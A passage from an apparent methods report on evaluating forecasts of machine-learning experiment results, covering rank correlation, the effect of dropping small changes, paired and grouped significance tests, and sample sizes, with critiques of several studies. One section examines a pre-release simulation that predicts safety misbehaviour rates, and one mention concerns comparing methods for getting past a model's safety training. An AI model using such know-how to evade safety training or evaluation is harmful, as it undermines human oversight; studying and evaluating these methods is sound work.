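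An evaluator could score training forecasts the same way, replacing the metric's p-value with the forecaster's probability of a fall. The observed rise of 2 points has a p-value of 0.11, so a forecaster who gave a fall a 10% probability would score 0.99. Unlike in the translation version, the p-value would have to account for seed variance.

This adaptation has two drawbacks.

The credit is not a proper scoring rule, because forecasters can raise their expected score by overstating their confidence. When effects are clear, a forecaster who is 60% sure of a rise expects 0.52 for reporting 60% and 0.60 for reporting 100%. This matters little for translation metrics, whose p-values can't be adjusted to raise the score, but it matters for forecasters, who choose the probabilities they report. The chance rate also depends on the data. Someone who always says 50% gets about 0.5 per case when every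 effect is clear and 0.75 on average when no recipe has any effect.

### Rank correlation and average error

A forecaster who predicts the size of each change can be scored without a band or labels. Wang, Liu and colleagues use two measures for this in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*. The mean absolute error is the average distance between predicted and measured gains. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the predictions with the order of the results, and runs from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical).

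They collected 2,653 experiments in nine research environments and asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the gain from changes it had not seen. In one condition it had no records of past experiments, and in the other it had records from the same environment. The last column gives the standard deviation between runs of the unchanged recipe, where they measured it.

| Environment | Error without records | Error with records | Rank correlation without | Rank correlation with | Run-to-run standard deviation |
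|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, OLMo3-100M (thousandths of a bit per byte) | 29.3 | 20.3 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 5.4 |
| Diffusion model (same unit) | 19.5 | 8.8 | 0.46 | 0.78 | – |
| Mathematics training (points) | 1.58 | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Code training (points) | 5.98 | 4.17 | 0.48 | 0.62 | – |
| Inference speed (tokens per second) | 13.19 | 1.34 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.56 |

The records improved results on both measures in every setting, and the model also beat two simple statistical methods given the same records. On OLMo3-100M, having the records mattered more than the choice of model. Thirteen language models had rank correlations between −0.36 and 0.62 without the records, and between 0.64 and 0.90 with them.

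Records from other environments helped less. Across five pretraining environments, they raised the average rank correlation from 0.63 to 0.73. The correlation improved in all five, but the 95% interval for the improvement included zero in two. Those intervals come from resampling the test cases with the measured gains held fixed, so they don't include seed variance.

Noise accounts for a fair part of the smaller errors, as it did in the mathematics environment. In the Qwen3 environment, predictions based on other environments missed by 7.8 thousandths on average. Even predictions made with perfect knowledge of the medians would miss by about 4.0 thousandths if changed recipes vary as much as the unchanged one.

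Rank correlation can improve while average error gets worse. For OLMo3-190M, records from other environments raised the rank correlation from 0.72 to 0.78 but also raised the average error from 7.9 to 8.6 thousandths. A good score on either measure doesn't guarantee good decisions. Wang, Liu and colleagues had each method choose 3 of 16 candidate changes, and measured how much worse the best of the three was than the best of the sixteen. For inference speed, the language model's average error was a tenth of that of a method that copies the results of the most similar past experiments. But the language model's choices fell short by 2.53 tokens per second, and the copying method's by only 1.62. A likely reason is that configurations that fail a quality check count as having zero speed. Predicting those failures greatly reduces the average error but doesn't help to pick the best of the candidates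 that pass.

Scoring without a band can hide errors in direction. A forecaster who predicts gains of 1, 2 and 3 points for three recipes that lose 3, 2 and 1 points gets a perfect rank correlation despite being wrong about every direction. Average error can favor a forecast that gives no direction, because predicting zero for everything produces a small error when most changes are small. An evaluator should therefore include that forecast as a baseline, which Wang, Liu and colleagues do not do.

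Noise near zero is especially harmful to rank correlations, because they treat a 0.01-point difference between neighbours like a 5-point difference. Suppose that the 120 no-change outcomes in the invented set have no true effect, so noise alone determines their order, and the 80 moves are large enough for noise not to matter. A forecaster who ranks all 80 moves perfectly and predicts exactly zero for the rest gets a rank correlation of 0.89. If the same forecaster predicts tiny positive and negative changes for the 120, unrelated to the results, the correlation falls to 0.78, although the forecasts are practically identical. Rounding predictions to a step size fixed in advance would prevent most of this drop, but choosing the step size poses the same problem as choosing a noise band. Correlating sizes instead of ranks, as Dilanni and Deutsch do for translation metrics, is less sensitive to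 small changes.

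## What leaving out small changes does to reported accuracy

Researchers who test directional predictions often count only the larger changes, because noise may have determined the direction of the smaller ones. This usually raises reported accuracy, sometimes by 20 percentage points or more. Part of the increase comes from cleaner labels. The rest can come from keeping the easier cases, shifting the balance between "up" and "down", and no longer counting false alarms.

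### How far accuracy can rise

Suppose, as in the last section, that the true changes follow a bell curve around zero, that the noise has the same spread, and that a predictor gets the direction of every true change right. With every case counted, its predictions match the direction of the observed change 75% of the time. Leaving out small observed changes raises this figure by an amount we can calculate exactly.

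Let T be the true change, N the noise, O = T + N the observed change, and D = T − N. T and N are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, so the same is true of O and D. Since T = (O + D)/2, the observed direction is wrong only when D has the opposite sign from O and is larger in size.

Now let u be the share of all observed changes that are at least as large as this one, in either direction. D has the same spread as O, so it is larger in size with probability u, and in half of those cases it has the opposite sign. The predictor is therefore marked wrong with probability u/2. If the evaluator keeps only the largest share s of the observed changes, u is spread evenly between 0 and s and averages s/2. The average error is then s/4, which gives

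accuracy = 1 − s/4

When no cases are left out, s is 1 and the accuracy is 75%. The observed changes have a standard deviation of √2 standard errors, so a cut-off at 1.96 standard errors is 1.39 standard deviations from zero. Only 17% of cases lie beyond the cut-off, and the predictor is right in 96% of them.

The table adds a forecaster with partial knowledge, whose predictions follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5 with the true changes.

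| Observed changes counted | Share kept | Coin | Partial knowledge | Knows every true change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 50% | 61.5% | 75.0% |
| Beyond 1 standard error | 48% | 50% | 68.5% | 88.0% |
| Beyond 1.96 standard errors | 17% | 50% | 75.4% | 95.9% |

The strictest cut-off removes 83% of cases. The predictor who knows every true change is right on 71% of those cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so removing them discards information as well as noise.

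Some of the increase would occur even without noise, because someone with a rough idea of each effect is less likely to get the sign of a large one wrong. With perfect measurements, the forecaster with partial knowledge would be right 67% of the time overall and 85% of the time on the largest 17% of changes. Dividing by the ceiling doesn't correct for this. In the table, this forecaster's skill rises from 0.46 with all cases to 0.55 with the strictest cut-off, although the forecasts are the same.

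Leaving out small changes makes an overall tendency up or down stronger among the cases that remain. Suppose the observed changes follow a bell curve whose average is half a standard deviation above zero. Always predicting "up" is then right 69% of the time across all cases, and 91% of the time among changes more than two standard deviations from zero. A coin flip still scores 50% on those larger changes, so comparing predictions with a coin flip doesn't reveal the shift. The evaluator has to recalculate the base rates for the remaining cases.

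If the evaluator drops cases where nothing happens, a forecaster isn't penalized for predicting a change in them. Dropping these cases raised the three-way predictor's accuracy on directional calls from 52% to 90% on the invented set. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem when they tried stricter floors on AlignmentForecastBench, because they relabeled small rises as "not emerged" and kept them in the test.

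### OpenAI's deployment simulation

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) shows all of these effects. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply, and had an unreleased model write a new one. A grading model then measured how often the new replies contained misbehavior. If the unreleased model misbehaved more often than its predecessor in the simulation, they predicted that the rate would rise after release.

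In the paper's headline result, the simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13 cases (92%) where a behaviour category's real rate changed at least 1.5-fold. The main baseline, Challenging Prompts, uses prompts from real users that had caused misbehaviour before, and it was right in 7 of the 13 (54%). The full comparison covers nine kinds of disallowed content in three model releases, or 27 cases, and the paper lists the results for each. This report adds "Always up" for comparison.

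| Change in the real rate | Cases | Simulation | Challenging Prompts | "Always up" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) | 8 (62%) |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) | 6 (43%) |
| All | 27 | 20 (74%) | 16 (59%) | 14 (52%) |

Leaving out the small changes widens the simulation's lead over Challenging Prompts from 15 percentage points to 38. On those small changes, Challenging Prompts was right once more than the simulation. Rises also make up a larger share of the 13 larger changes than of the full set, so always predicting "up" beats Challenging Prompts on them.

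Part of the remaining gap depends on how ties are scored. Challenging Prompts found no extremist content from any of the models, so it predicted a tie for extremism in all three releases, and the researchers counted each tie as wrong. The changes in extremism were all large enough to pass the filter, so these ties also counted as wrong in the filtered score. With half credit for ties, Challenging Prompts would score 65% both with and without the filter.

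Williams and colleagues report 84% accuracy for the simulation across all tracked categories, including kinds of misalignment that have no equivalent in Challenging Prompts. The wording suggests that this figure, too, covers only changes of at least 1.5-fold.

The 1.5-fold threshold was not fixed in advance as part of a test. The preregistered comparisons scored the predicted rates by how likely they made the observed counts, and did not involve direction. The 92% is therefore a description of the data. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were made without knowledge of the outcomes, but those for the two earlier releases were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the simulation and Challenging Prompts each got 7 of 9 directions right. Of the four changes that passed the filter, the simulation got all four right and Challenging Prompts got two.

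One preregistered test compared the simulation with a forecast that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model. Across all 20 categories, the simulation was not significantly better (p = 0.66). It came closer to the real rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. A no-change forecast is bound to do badly on cases chosen because they changed, so the 8 out of 11 result is weak evidence about which method to use for a new model.

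OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) justifies the filter on the grounds that large changes are the most important ones to estimate correctly before a release. This is reasonable, since a developer loses little by misjudging whether a rate will rise from 11.3 to 11.4 per 100,000 replies, as the rate of violent content did between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. There is also a statistical reason for the filter. Williams and colleagues found that a category's rate typically varied more from week to week under the same model than it changed from one model to the next. They caution that updates to system prompts contributed to this variation, but the finding still suggests that many of the 14 smaller changes have no trustworthy direction.

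A fixed ratio is a poor filter for noise. Extremism passed the filter three times with rates between 0.1 and 4.6 per 100,000, where a few incidents can double a rate. Disallowed sexual content rose from 88.7 to 110.2 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but did not pass because the rise was only 1.2-fold. If those rates come from about 200,000 and 700,000 graded replies (the numbers of conversations sampled), the rise is 2.8 times its sampling standard error. Weekly variation could still account for it, but the simulation had predicted a fall, and the filter removed that error from the headline figure. A threshold for each category, based on its own weekly variation, would separate real changes from noise better.

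The larger problem for a developer is that before a release, they know only which rates the simulation predicts will change at least 1.5-fold, not which ones will. By the paper's rounded rates, the simulation predicted changes that large in 12 of the 27 cases and got the direction right in 10 of them (83%). Only 7 of the 12 rates actually changed at least 1.5-fold. In the most extreme case, the simulation predicted that GPT-5.2 would give unsafe answers about self-harm less than a fifth as often as GPT-5.1, but the real rate fell only from 5.5 to 5.0. That prediction counts as correct on direction, but it would have badly misled a developer who relied on it.

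The filter also matters when comparing versions of the method. When the researchers replaced OpenAI's private data with WildChat, a public collection of conversations, they correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. They mention no size filter for that figure, so it is fairer to compare it with the 74% for all cases than with the 92%, although the categories differ.

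### 288 ideas for machine-learning experiments

A cut-off can also use a unit that can be mistaken for a measure of noise. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three language models propose and implement 288 changes to working solutions for eight machine-learning tasks, such as identifying dog breeds or predicting taxi fares. Five models then predicted each new score from the current code, its score and the proposed change. Excluding failed runs and unusable predictions left 269 changes.

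Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the right direction for 82% of the ideas, Claude Fable 5.1 for 78%, GPT-6 Astra for 76%, GLM-5.3 for 72% and Kimi K3 for 69%. Accuracy rose for all five models when Bansal and colleagues left out changes smaller than 0.25σ. They left these out because the sign of such a small change may depend on how the data happened to be split.

Here σ is the standard deviation of all the measured changes on a task, not of repeated runs of the same idea. Each idea was run only once, so the noise between runs was not measured. A cut-off of 0.25σ could therefore be several times the noise on one task and well below it on another. The researchers acknowledge that part of each measured change may be noise, and that they don't know what score a perfect predictor could reach.

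This σ also depends on which other ideas are in the set. Suppose a task has 36 ideas, of which 35 move the score by exactly 1 point, about half of them up and half down, and one breaks training and lowers the score by 30 points. Then σ is about 5.1 points and the cut-off is about 1.3, so the one failure excludes the other 35 ideas from the test. In the real results, most ideas cluster near zero, but some change the score by more than 3σ.

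In another of their experiments, two models each implemented the same 66 ideas, and 58 pairs of results were within 0.25σ of each other. However, 25 pairs had exactly the same score, which would be very unlikely if each run had fresh randomness. The comparison therefore probably shows how much the implementer matters, not how much the seed does, so it is only weak evidence that 0.25σ is a reasonable cut-off for noise.

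The choice of ideas also made direction easier to predict. To get a good spread of outcomes, the researchers asked the models to write half of the ideas to improve the score and half to worsen it, with all of them sounding like ordinary proposals. Ideas meant to improve the score did so 88% of the time when Fable 5.1 wrote them, 62% for GPT-6 Astra and 52% for Kimi K3. Ideas meant to worsen the score improved it 15%, 15% and 27% of the time, in the same order. Someone who knew only what each idea was meant to do would therefore be right about 74% of the time. The predictors were not told this, but a good engineer can often recognise an idea that was written to fail. That ability would help less in ordinary research, where nobody sets out to make the score worse.

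### Picking the better of two

Several groups have asked which of two options will score higher, instead of whether a score will go up or down. Small differences are still a problem, because two options can be nearly tied.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) pairs competing research ideas, such as two methods for getting past a model's safety training, and labels one of them the winner. Frontier models without special training did no better than chance at predicting the winner. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes its pairs from public leaderboards and trains small models to name the winner. Both papers use a binary label, so a win by 0.1 points gets the same label as a win by 20.

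In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired up 895 solutions to 26 machine-learning tasks and had models predict the better solution in each pair. The better of their two main models, DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode, was right 61.5% of the time, compared with 50.8% for a rule that favours the more complex solution. They describe strict filtering to discard ambiguous pairs, but it removed under 2% of them, leaving 18,438 of the 18,786 possible pairs within tasks. More than half of the dropped pairs came from one task, predicting the popularity of pet photos.

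The 61.5% is therefore close to an unfiltered figure and isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 92%. If all the solutions to a task have similar scores, many pairs are near-ties that no predictor could call reliably. The ceiling formula from the last section applies here too, with the spread of true scores among solutions in place of the spread of true changes.

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) forecast which of two behaviours an intervention would raise more. Their forecasts were right for 58% to 62% of all pairs, depending on the model. Accuracy was 48% to 53% on the quarter of pairs with the most similar measured effects and 70% to 73% on the quarter with the largest differences. A method that carried out the intervention and read the result from the model's activations also scored only 49% to 52% on the quarter with the most similar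 effects. The same forecasts could therefore be reported as about 60% accurate on all pairs or over 70% accurate on the pairs with the largest differences.

Reporting accuracy by size of difference, with the number of pairs in each group, is more useful than giving a single percentage. Readers can then see how large a difference must be before the predictions work, and can compare studies with different mixes of easy and hard cases.

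### Selecting by predicted size

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed direction to its internal activations as it generates text. Steering a model to be more concise may also make it less careful about uncertainty. Ong and colleagues measured such side effects for 67 behaviours in three small models, then tested whether they could be predicted from ordinary, unsteered text. Their method estimates how the added direction will pass through the model's later layers, and then how strongly the result will register on a detector for each behaviour.

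Their main figure for direction covers the tenth of effects that the method predicted to be largest. The method got the sign right for 68%, 78% and 71% of these in the three models, while always giving the more common sign would have been right 50% to 58% of the time. Someone about to steer a model can make the same selection by ranking the predicted side effects, and can expect roughly seven in ten of the signs in the top tenth to be right.

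The researchers also report accuracy for the flagged effects in the top tenth by measured size. The table compares their method with cosine similarity, an older check that measures only whether two steering directions point the same way.

| Effects counted | Model | New method | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top tenth by predicted size | Gemma-3-4B | 68% | 66% |
| | Gemma-3-12B | 78% | 75% |
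| | Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 67% |
| Also in the top tenth by measured size | Gemma-3-4B | 90% | 95% |
| | Gemma-3-12B | 97% | 89% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 94% |

Adding the filter on measured size raises the new method's accuracy by about 20 points and puts cosine similarity ahead in two of the three models. The differences between the methods in the first three rows are small enough to be chance. A user can apply this second filter only after steering the model and measuring the result, when a prediction is no longer needed. The 90% to 97% accuracy also applies to only about a fifth of the large effects, because the flagged tenth contained no more of them than that.

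Ong and colleagues set effects that fail their significance test to zero in their main results, but they do not state how they count these effects when calculating sign accuracy. The choice matters because only 33% to 50% of the pairs of behaviours they tested had a significant effect. If effects set to zero counted as wrong for any predicted sign, and made up a sizeable part of the flagged tenth, always predicting the more common sign would probably score below 50%. It scored 50% to 58%, which suggests that the researchers either used the raw signs or left those effects out. If they used the raw signs, noise would lower the reported accuracy of 68% to 78%, and if they left the effects out, that accuracy would overstate how often a flagged warning is right.

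Selecting cases by predicted size can give the same accuracy as selecting them by observed size. In the bell-curve example, the forecaster with partial knowledge is right 75.4% of the time both on the 17% of cases with the largest observed changes and on the 17% for which it predicts the largest changes, because the calculation is the same with the forecast and the outcome swapped. Real forecasts may do worse when selected by predicted size if their sizes carry little information. An evaluator can check this by fixing a cut-off on predicted size before seeing the results, reporting the share of cases it keeps, and scoring all of them, including those that turn out to be no change.

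### When the dropped labels agree better

In one study, removing unreliable labels lowered the forecaster's score, although it should raise the score of a skilled forecaster. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, tested whether a language model could predict the winners of A/B tests, in which a website shows visitors one of two versions of a page at random and compares how many of them buy or sign up. The model, Gemini 3 Flash, saw screenshots of both versions and voted 16 to 20 times on each test. Squoosh, the company behind the study, sells such predictions, but it discloses the conflict of interest and reports many results that count against its product.

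The tests came from the case library of an agency that helps companies improve their websites. Of the 336 winner labels, 152 came from tests with a statistically significant difference, 148 (44%) from tests without one, and 36 from tests with no published statistics. Because version B, the changed page, won about 76% of the tests, Dooskin used kappa, which weather forecasters call the Heidke score, instead of plain accuracy. Kappa was 0.141 on all labels (95% interval 0.034 to 0.248) and 0.108 on those from significant tests (−0.049 to 0.264).

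Dooskin attributes this pattern to a shared prior. The agency's staff may have learned conventional ideas about which designs work from experience, and the language model may have learned the same ideas from its training data. When a test has no clear result, those ideas could influence which version the agency presents as the winner, and the model would predict the same version for the same reason. The model's agreement with the labels would then not be evidence that it can predict what visitors do.

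The two kappas can't establish this, because each lies well inside the other's interval. If the overall kappa is roughly an average of the groups' kappas, weighted by number of tests, then the labels not known to be significant have a kappa of about 0.17, which differs from 0.108 by only about half the standard error of the difference.

There are other reasons for caution. The non-significant tests had a median p-value of 0.13, which corresponds to a difference of about 1.5 standard errors. In the bell-curve example, the observed direction is right 86% of the time for a difference that large, so errors in these labels should lower kappa only modestly. The original page also won a larger share of the non-significant tests (30%) than of the significant ones (20%). A judge who picks the original in 40% of the tests it won and 25% of those it lost would have a kappa of 0.15 on the non-significant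 tests and 0.13 on the significant ones, even with no shared beliefs. And if the agency recorded the version with the higher sales rate as the winner, its beliefs could affect only which tests it included.

Dooskin has better evidence that people and models share beliefs that don't match the outcomes. Fifteen professionals each judged 50 significant tests from the library. They agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.53, but with the real winners at −0.03. Two language models agreed with each other at 0.74 and with the winners at only about 0.2. A forecaster can therefore score well against any set of labels that people who share its beliefs helped to choose. For training forecasts, this risk is greatest when researchers publish mainly the results they expected.

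The study also tested a filter that a user could apply, based on how strongly the model's repeated votes agreed. When one version led by at least 60% of the votes, which happened in 49% of tests, kappa on the significant labels rose to 0.311 (0.025 to 0.555). That was the best of four settings, and Dooskin labels it exploratory. A preregistered test on 109 other cases used the strictest setting, which keeps only cases with unanimous votes. The model was right on 25 of the 33 cases kept (75.8%).

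Kappa on those 33 cases was −0.100. Version B had won 31 of them, so always answering "B" would have been right 93.9% of the time. The model picked the original page six times, wrongly each time, and missed both tests that the original had won. Dooskin gives an interval from −0.200 to 0 and treats the result as inconclusive because 33 cases are too few. Version B won about 76% of tests in the whole library but 94% here, so even a filter that the user can apply in advance can change the base rate.

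## Testing whether the skill is real and reporting the result

On the invented set of 200 outcomes, the two-way predictor got the direction right for 55 of the 80 outcomes that moved. Guessing by coin flip would get 40 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(80 × ½ × ½), or 4.47. The predictor got 15 more than the average for guessing, which is z = 15/4.47 = 3.4 standard deviations above it. Guessing would do this well about once in 1,900 tries.

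"Always up", however, gets 50 of the 80 right. Comparing two forecasters on the same outcomes requires only the cases where one is right and the other wrong, which here are the 35 moves that the predictor called "down". The predictor was right on 20 of them and "always up" on the other 15. By the sign test, a split at least that uneven would happen about half the time if the two were equally good (exact p = 0.50), so there is no evidence that the predictor beats "always up". The 120 no-change outcomes don't affect this comparison, as long as the tie rule gives "up" and "down" the same credit on them.

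Statisticians call this paired comparison the McNemar test. The exact version is overly cautious. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) found that its false-alarm rate at the 5% level was barely above 3% even with 100 pairs. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. Its false-alarm rate stayed below 5% in all 9,595 scenarios they tried. For a split of 20 to 15, the mid-p value is 0.41, which doesn't change the conclusion, but near the threshold the choice of version can decide whether a result is significant. In one of their examples, seven children developed an airway problem after a transplant and one recovered from it. The exact p-value is 0.070 and the mid-p value is 0.039.

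A lead of five could still reflect real skill. If the predictor truly wins 20 of every 35 disagreements, an evaluator would need about 380 disagreements for an 80% chance of detecting that skill. Collecting that many would take roughly 870 moves, or 2,200 predictions if 60% of outcomes are no change.

A simple rule can also match a perfect score. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed language models the first fifth of two training runs and asked which run would end with the lower loss. In 36 pairs, the runs differed by a code change that took effect only after that point. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each got all 36 right, while picking the run with the lower loss so far was right 46% of the time. But the change raised the final loss every time, so always picking the run without the described change would also have got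 all 36.

Zhao and colleagues therefore trained another 72 runs, making 36 pairs. The described change hurt in 18 pairs and helped in the other 18. The simple rule now got half of the pairs right, while GPT-5.6 Sol got all 36 and Claude Opus 5 got 35. Without the descriptions, both models scored close to 50%. This is good evidence that the models could predict from the descriptions whether the change would raise or lower the loss, though the test covered only one kind of change, with large effects.

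### Outcomes that share a run or a baseline

The calculations for the invented set treat its 80 moves as independent evidence, but such moves are often not independent. When evaluators measure many behaviours on each trained model, as on AlignmentForecastBench, one dataset or seed can shift several scores together.

Correlation between behaviours matters when the forecaster's calls are correlated too. Someone who tosses a separate coin for each behaviour gets independent results, however strongly the behaviours are linked. But a forecaster who guesses once per dataset that "this data looks bad" and calls "up" for every behaviour can get eight calls right with a single lucky guess.

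If each run contributes m moves, and the correctness of two calls on the same run has a correlation ρ, the effective number of independent moves is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose the 80 moves come from 10 runs with 8 moves each, and ρ is 0.2. The effective number of moves is 80/2.4, or about 33, and z falls from 3.4 to 3.4/√2.4, or about 2.2. With only ten runs, the evaluator should also replace the normal distribution with a t-distribution with nine degrees of freedom. This raises the 5% threshold from 1.96 to 2.26, so the lead over coin-flipping falls just short of significance.

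The correction can be larger. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, analysed a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. The standard error was 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he grouped them by passage. To calculate a grouped standard error for directional calls, the evaluator gives each call a score s (1 if right, 0 if wrong), subtracts the average score, adds up the results within each run, and squares each run's total:

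SE = (1/n) × √(sum over runs of (sum of (s − average) within the run)²)

*evalci* (2026) presents a Python library for paired and grouped comparisons of this kind.

**Resampling by run** avoids the formula. The evaluator draws ten runs at random with replacement, keeps all the calls from each run drawn, recalculates the score, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the scores is the interval. Suppose ten runs of 8 calls each have 8, 8, 8, 6, 6, 5, 5, 4, 3 and 2 correct calls. Resampling then gives an interval for accuracy of about 53% to 84%, while a t-interval based on the ten runs is 50% to 88%.

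The wider interval is safer here. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small tests and found that both resampling and the usual bell-curve formula produce intervals that are too narrow. Even with 100 independent questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Grouping the standard errors did not fix this when there were few questions. They recommend Bayesian intervals for grouped data, and either Bayesian or Wilson intervals (a standard method for proportions) for independent questions.

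A **permutation test** gives a p-value without assuming a bell curve, but it has to keep each run's calls together. To test the predictor against a coin, the evaluator can reverse all the calls in a run, which turns 8 right out of 8 into 0, and 5 into 3. Ten runs give 1,024 combinations of reversed and unreversed runs. In 7.8% of them, the predictor's lead or deficit against the coin is at least as large as its actual lead, so the p-value is 0.08, compared with 0.001 when all 80 moves are treated as independent.

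A different permutation tests whether the forecaster knows anything about the particular dataset. The evaluator swaps whole sets of forecasts between datasets, so that the forecast for each behaviour in dataset A is scored against the result for the same behaviour in dataset B. A forecaster who gives the same answers for every dataset, however well chosen, gets the same score after every swap and so shows no skill on this test. The test works only if the runs are comparable, for example if they all start from the same model.

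Results affected by the same chance variation should go in the same group. If five models each train on the same dataset, all five runs may belong in one group. When Zhao and colleagues calculate intervals for their main benchmark, they group runs that continue or branch off from one another. For the 36 pairs above, they used the six seeds as the groups. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than picking the current leader on all six seeds, which gives p = 2/2⁶ = 0.031, the smallest value possible with six groups. By comparison, the chance of guessing 36 independent coin tosses correctly is about 1 in 69 billion.

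They also tested the models on 603 pairs of older training runs from 24 groups. GPT-5.6 Sol chose a better run to continue than the current leader in 5 groups, a worse one in 2, and an equally good one in 17 (p = 0.45). Claude Opus 5 chose a better run in 7 groups, a worse one in 2, and an equally good one in 15 (p = 0.18). Despite the large number of pairs, only the groups that weren't ties could show a difference, and there were seven of these for GPT-5.6 Sol and nine for Claude Opus 5.

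When observed changes share a baseline, their noise is correlated, and none of these methods removes that correlation. If every changed recipe has one run and they all share b equally noisy baseline runs, the correlation between the noise in any two observed changes is 1/(b + 1). That is 0.5 with a single baseline run, 0.25 with three and 0.09 with ten. Resampling only the changed runs keeps the baseline fixed, so the interval doesn't include the baseline's error. The evaluator can resample the baseline runs too if there are several, but with only one should at least compare the forecaster with "always up", which gains just as much from a baseline that happens to be too low.

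### The Pesaran–Timmermann test

Economists have a standard test for directional forecasts, which Pesaran and Timmermann (1992), in *A Simple Nonparametric Test of Predictive Performance*, introduced. It compares the accuracy A with M, the chance rate for shuffled calls that the Heidke score also uses. Let bᵢ be the base rate of label i and cᵢ the share of calls that name it. For a large sample,

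z = (A − M) / √([M(1 − M) − V₁ − V₂]/n)

where M = Σbᵢcᵢ, V₁ = Σbᵢcᵢ² − M² and V₂ = Σcᵢbᵢ² − M². The last two terms allow for the fact that M itself comes from the data.

Of the 80 moves, 62.5% were up, and the predictor called 56.25% of them "up". Shuffled calls would be right 51.6% of the time on average, and the predictor was right 68.75% of the time, so z = 3.2. This tests whether the calls contain information about direction, while the comparison with "always up" tests whether they are more accurate than that fixed guess. The calls do contain information, since outcomes were up after 78% of the "up" calls and only 43% of the "down" calls. But it wouldn't yet help much if you would otherwise always say "up", because a "down" call was right only 57% of the time.

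The formula also works for three labels, and it gives a z of 6.0 for the invented three-way predictor. But a paired comparison shows that this predictor is not significantly better than always predicting "no change". When the two disagreed, the predictor was right 37 times and "no change" was right 30 times (p of about 0.4).

With three labels, the ordinary chi-squared test of independence can't replace the Pesaran–Timmermann test, because it detects any relationship between calls and outcomes, including a useless one. Swapping the three-way predictor's "up" and "down" calls would leave the chi-squared statistic at 49, far above the 5% threshold of 9.5, but would reduce the Pesaran–Timmermann z to 0.6.

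The test has several limits:

- It is undefined for a forecaster who always gives the same answer.
- It can give too many false alarms in small samples. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Testing Dependence Among Serially Correlated Multi-Category Variables*, simulated unrelated calls and outcomes, and with 20 cases and three labels the 5% test gave a false alarm 11% of the time.
- It assumes independent cases. When their simulated series were highly persistent, with an autocorrelation of 0.8, the false-alarm rate was 15% to 25%, and it was no lower with 1,000 cases than with 50.

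A test of economists' forecasts of US growth from 1992 to 2005 indicated strong skill in predicting growth for the current year. After a correction for persistence, the evidence was robust only when growth was divided into four ranges, not two or three.

Training runs don't usually form a time series, but predictions grouped by run cause the same problem. Pesaran and Timmermann show that with two labels, their test is nearly identical to regressing the outcome (1 for up, 0 for down) on the call, so an evaluator can run that regression with standard errors clustered by run.

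The Python package statsmodels includes the two-way test, but it counts any value above zero as "up" and everything else as "down", so the evaluator has to remove the no-change outcomes first. If the evaluator instead codes the invented outcomes as 1, 0 and −1 and enters all 200, the test counts the 120 zeros as "down", and z drops from 3.2 to 1.7.

### How many predictions are enough

To distinguish an accuracy a from 50% with 80% power at the 5% level, the number of independent moves required is

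n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a))) / (a − 0.5)]²

The table also gives the number of predictions when 60% of outcomes fall inside the band and the evaluator drops them. The last column is the number of training runs when each run yields 8 moves with a correlation of 0.2.

| True accuracy on moves | Independent moves | Predictions | Runs if moves are correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 1,958 | 235 |
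| 60% | 194 | 485 | 59 |
| 65% | 85 | 213 | 26 |
| 70% | 47 | 118 | 14 |

Measuring more behaviours on the same runs takes little extra effort but soon stops helping. With a correlation of 0.2 between behaviours, one run never counts as more than 1/0.2 = 5 independent moves, even if the evaluator measures a hundred behaviours.

### More seeds or more comparisons

An evaluator with a fixed compute budget can train more seeds for each recipe or try more recipes. Suppose the budget covers 600 runs, each comparison has its own baseline, and both the seed noise and the true changes have a standard deviation of 2 points. The forecaster's predictions correlate at 0.5 with the true changes.

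| Runs on each side | Comparisons | Expected accuracy, no band | Expected z against a coin | Moves outside a 95% band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 59% | 3.2 | 33 |
| 3 | 100 | 63% | 2.5 | 22 |
| 10 | 30 | 65% | 1.7 | 13 |

Running more seeds per comparison improves the forecaster's accuracy, but it leaves fewer comparisons, and that loss outweighs the gain. Many noisy comparisons are therefore better evidence of skill than a few precise ones. New recipes also add independent groups, which extra seeds of an old recipe do not.

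The evaluator still needs to spend some of the budget on repeat runs to estimate the noise band and the ceiling, run equivalence tests, and make any decision about one particular recipe. A reasonable plan is to train most recipes once and a random subset several times.

Another option, which takes less compute, is to sample more answers from each trained model. In an example by Miller, sampling two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance of a score by a third, and sampling six reduces it by five-ninths. More answers can't reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. They also don't reduce seed noise, which Kirouane and Petrocheilos found to be the larger source of error in their Greek runs.

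### Checking other noise bands

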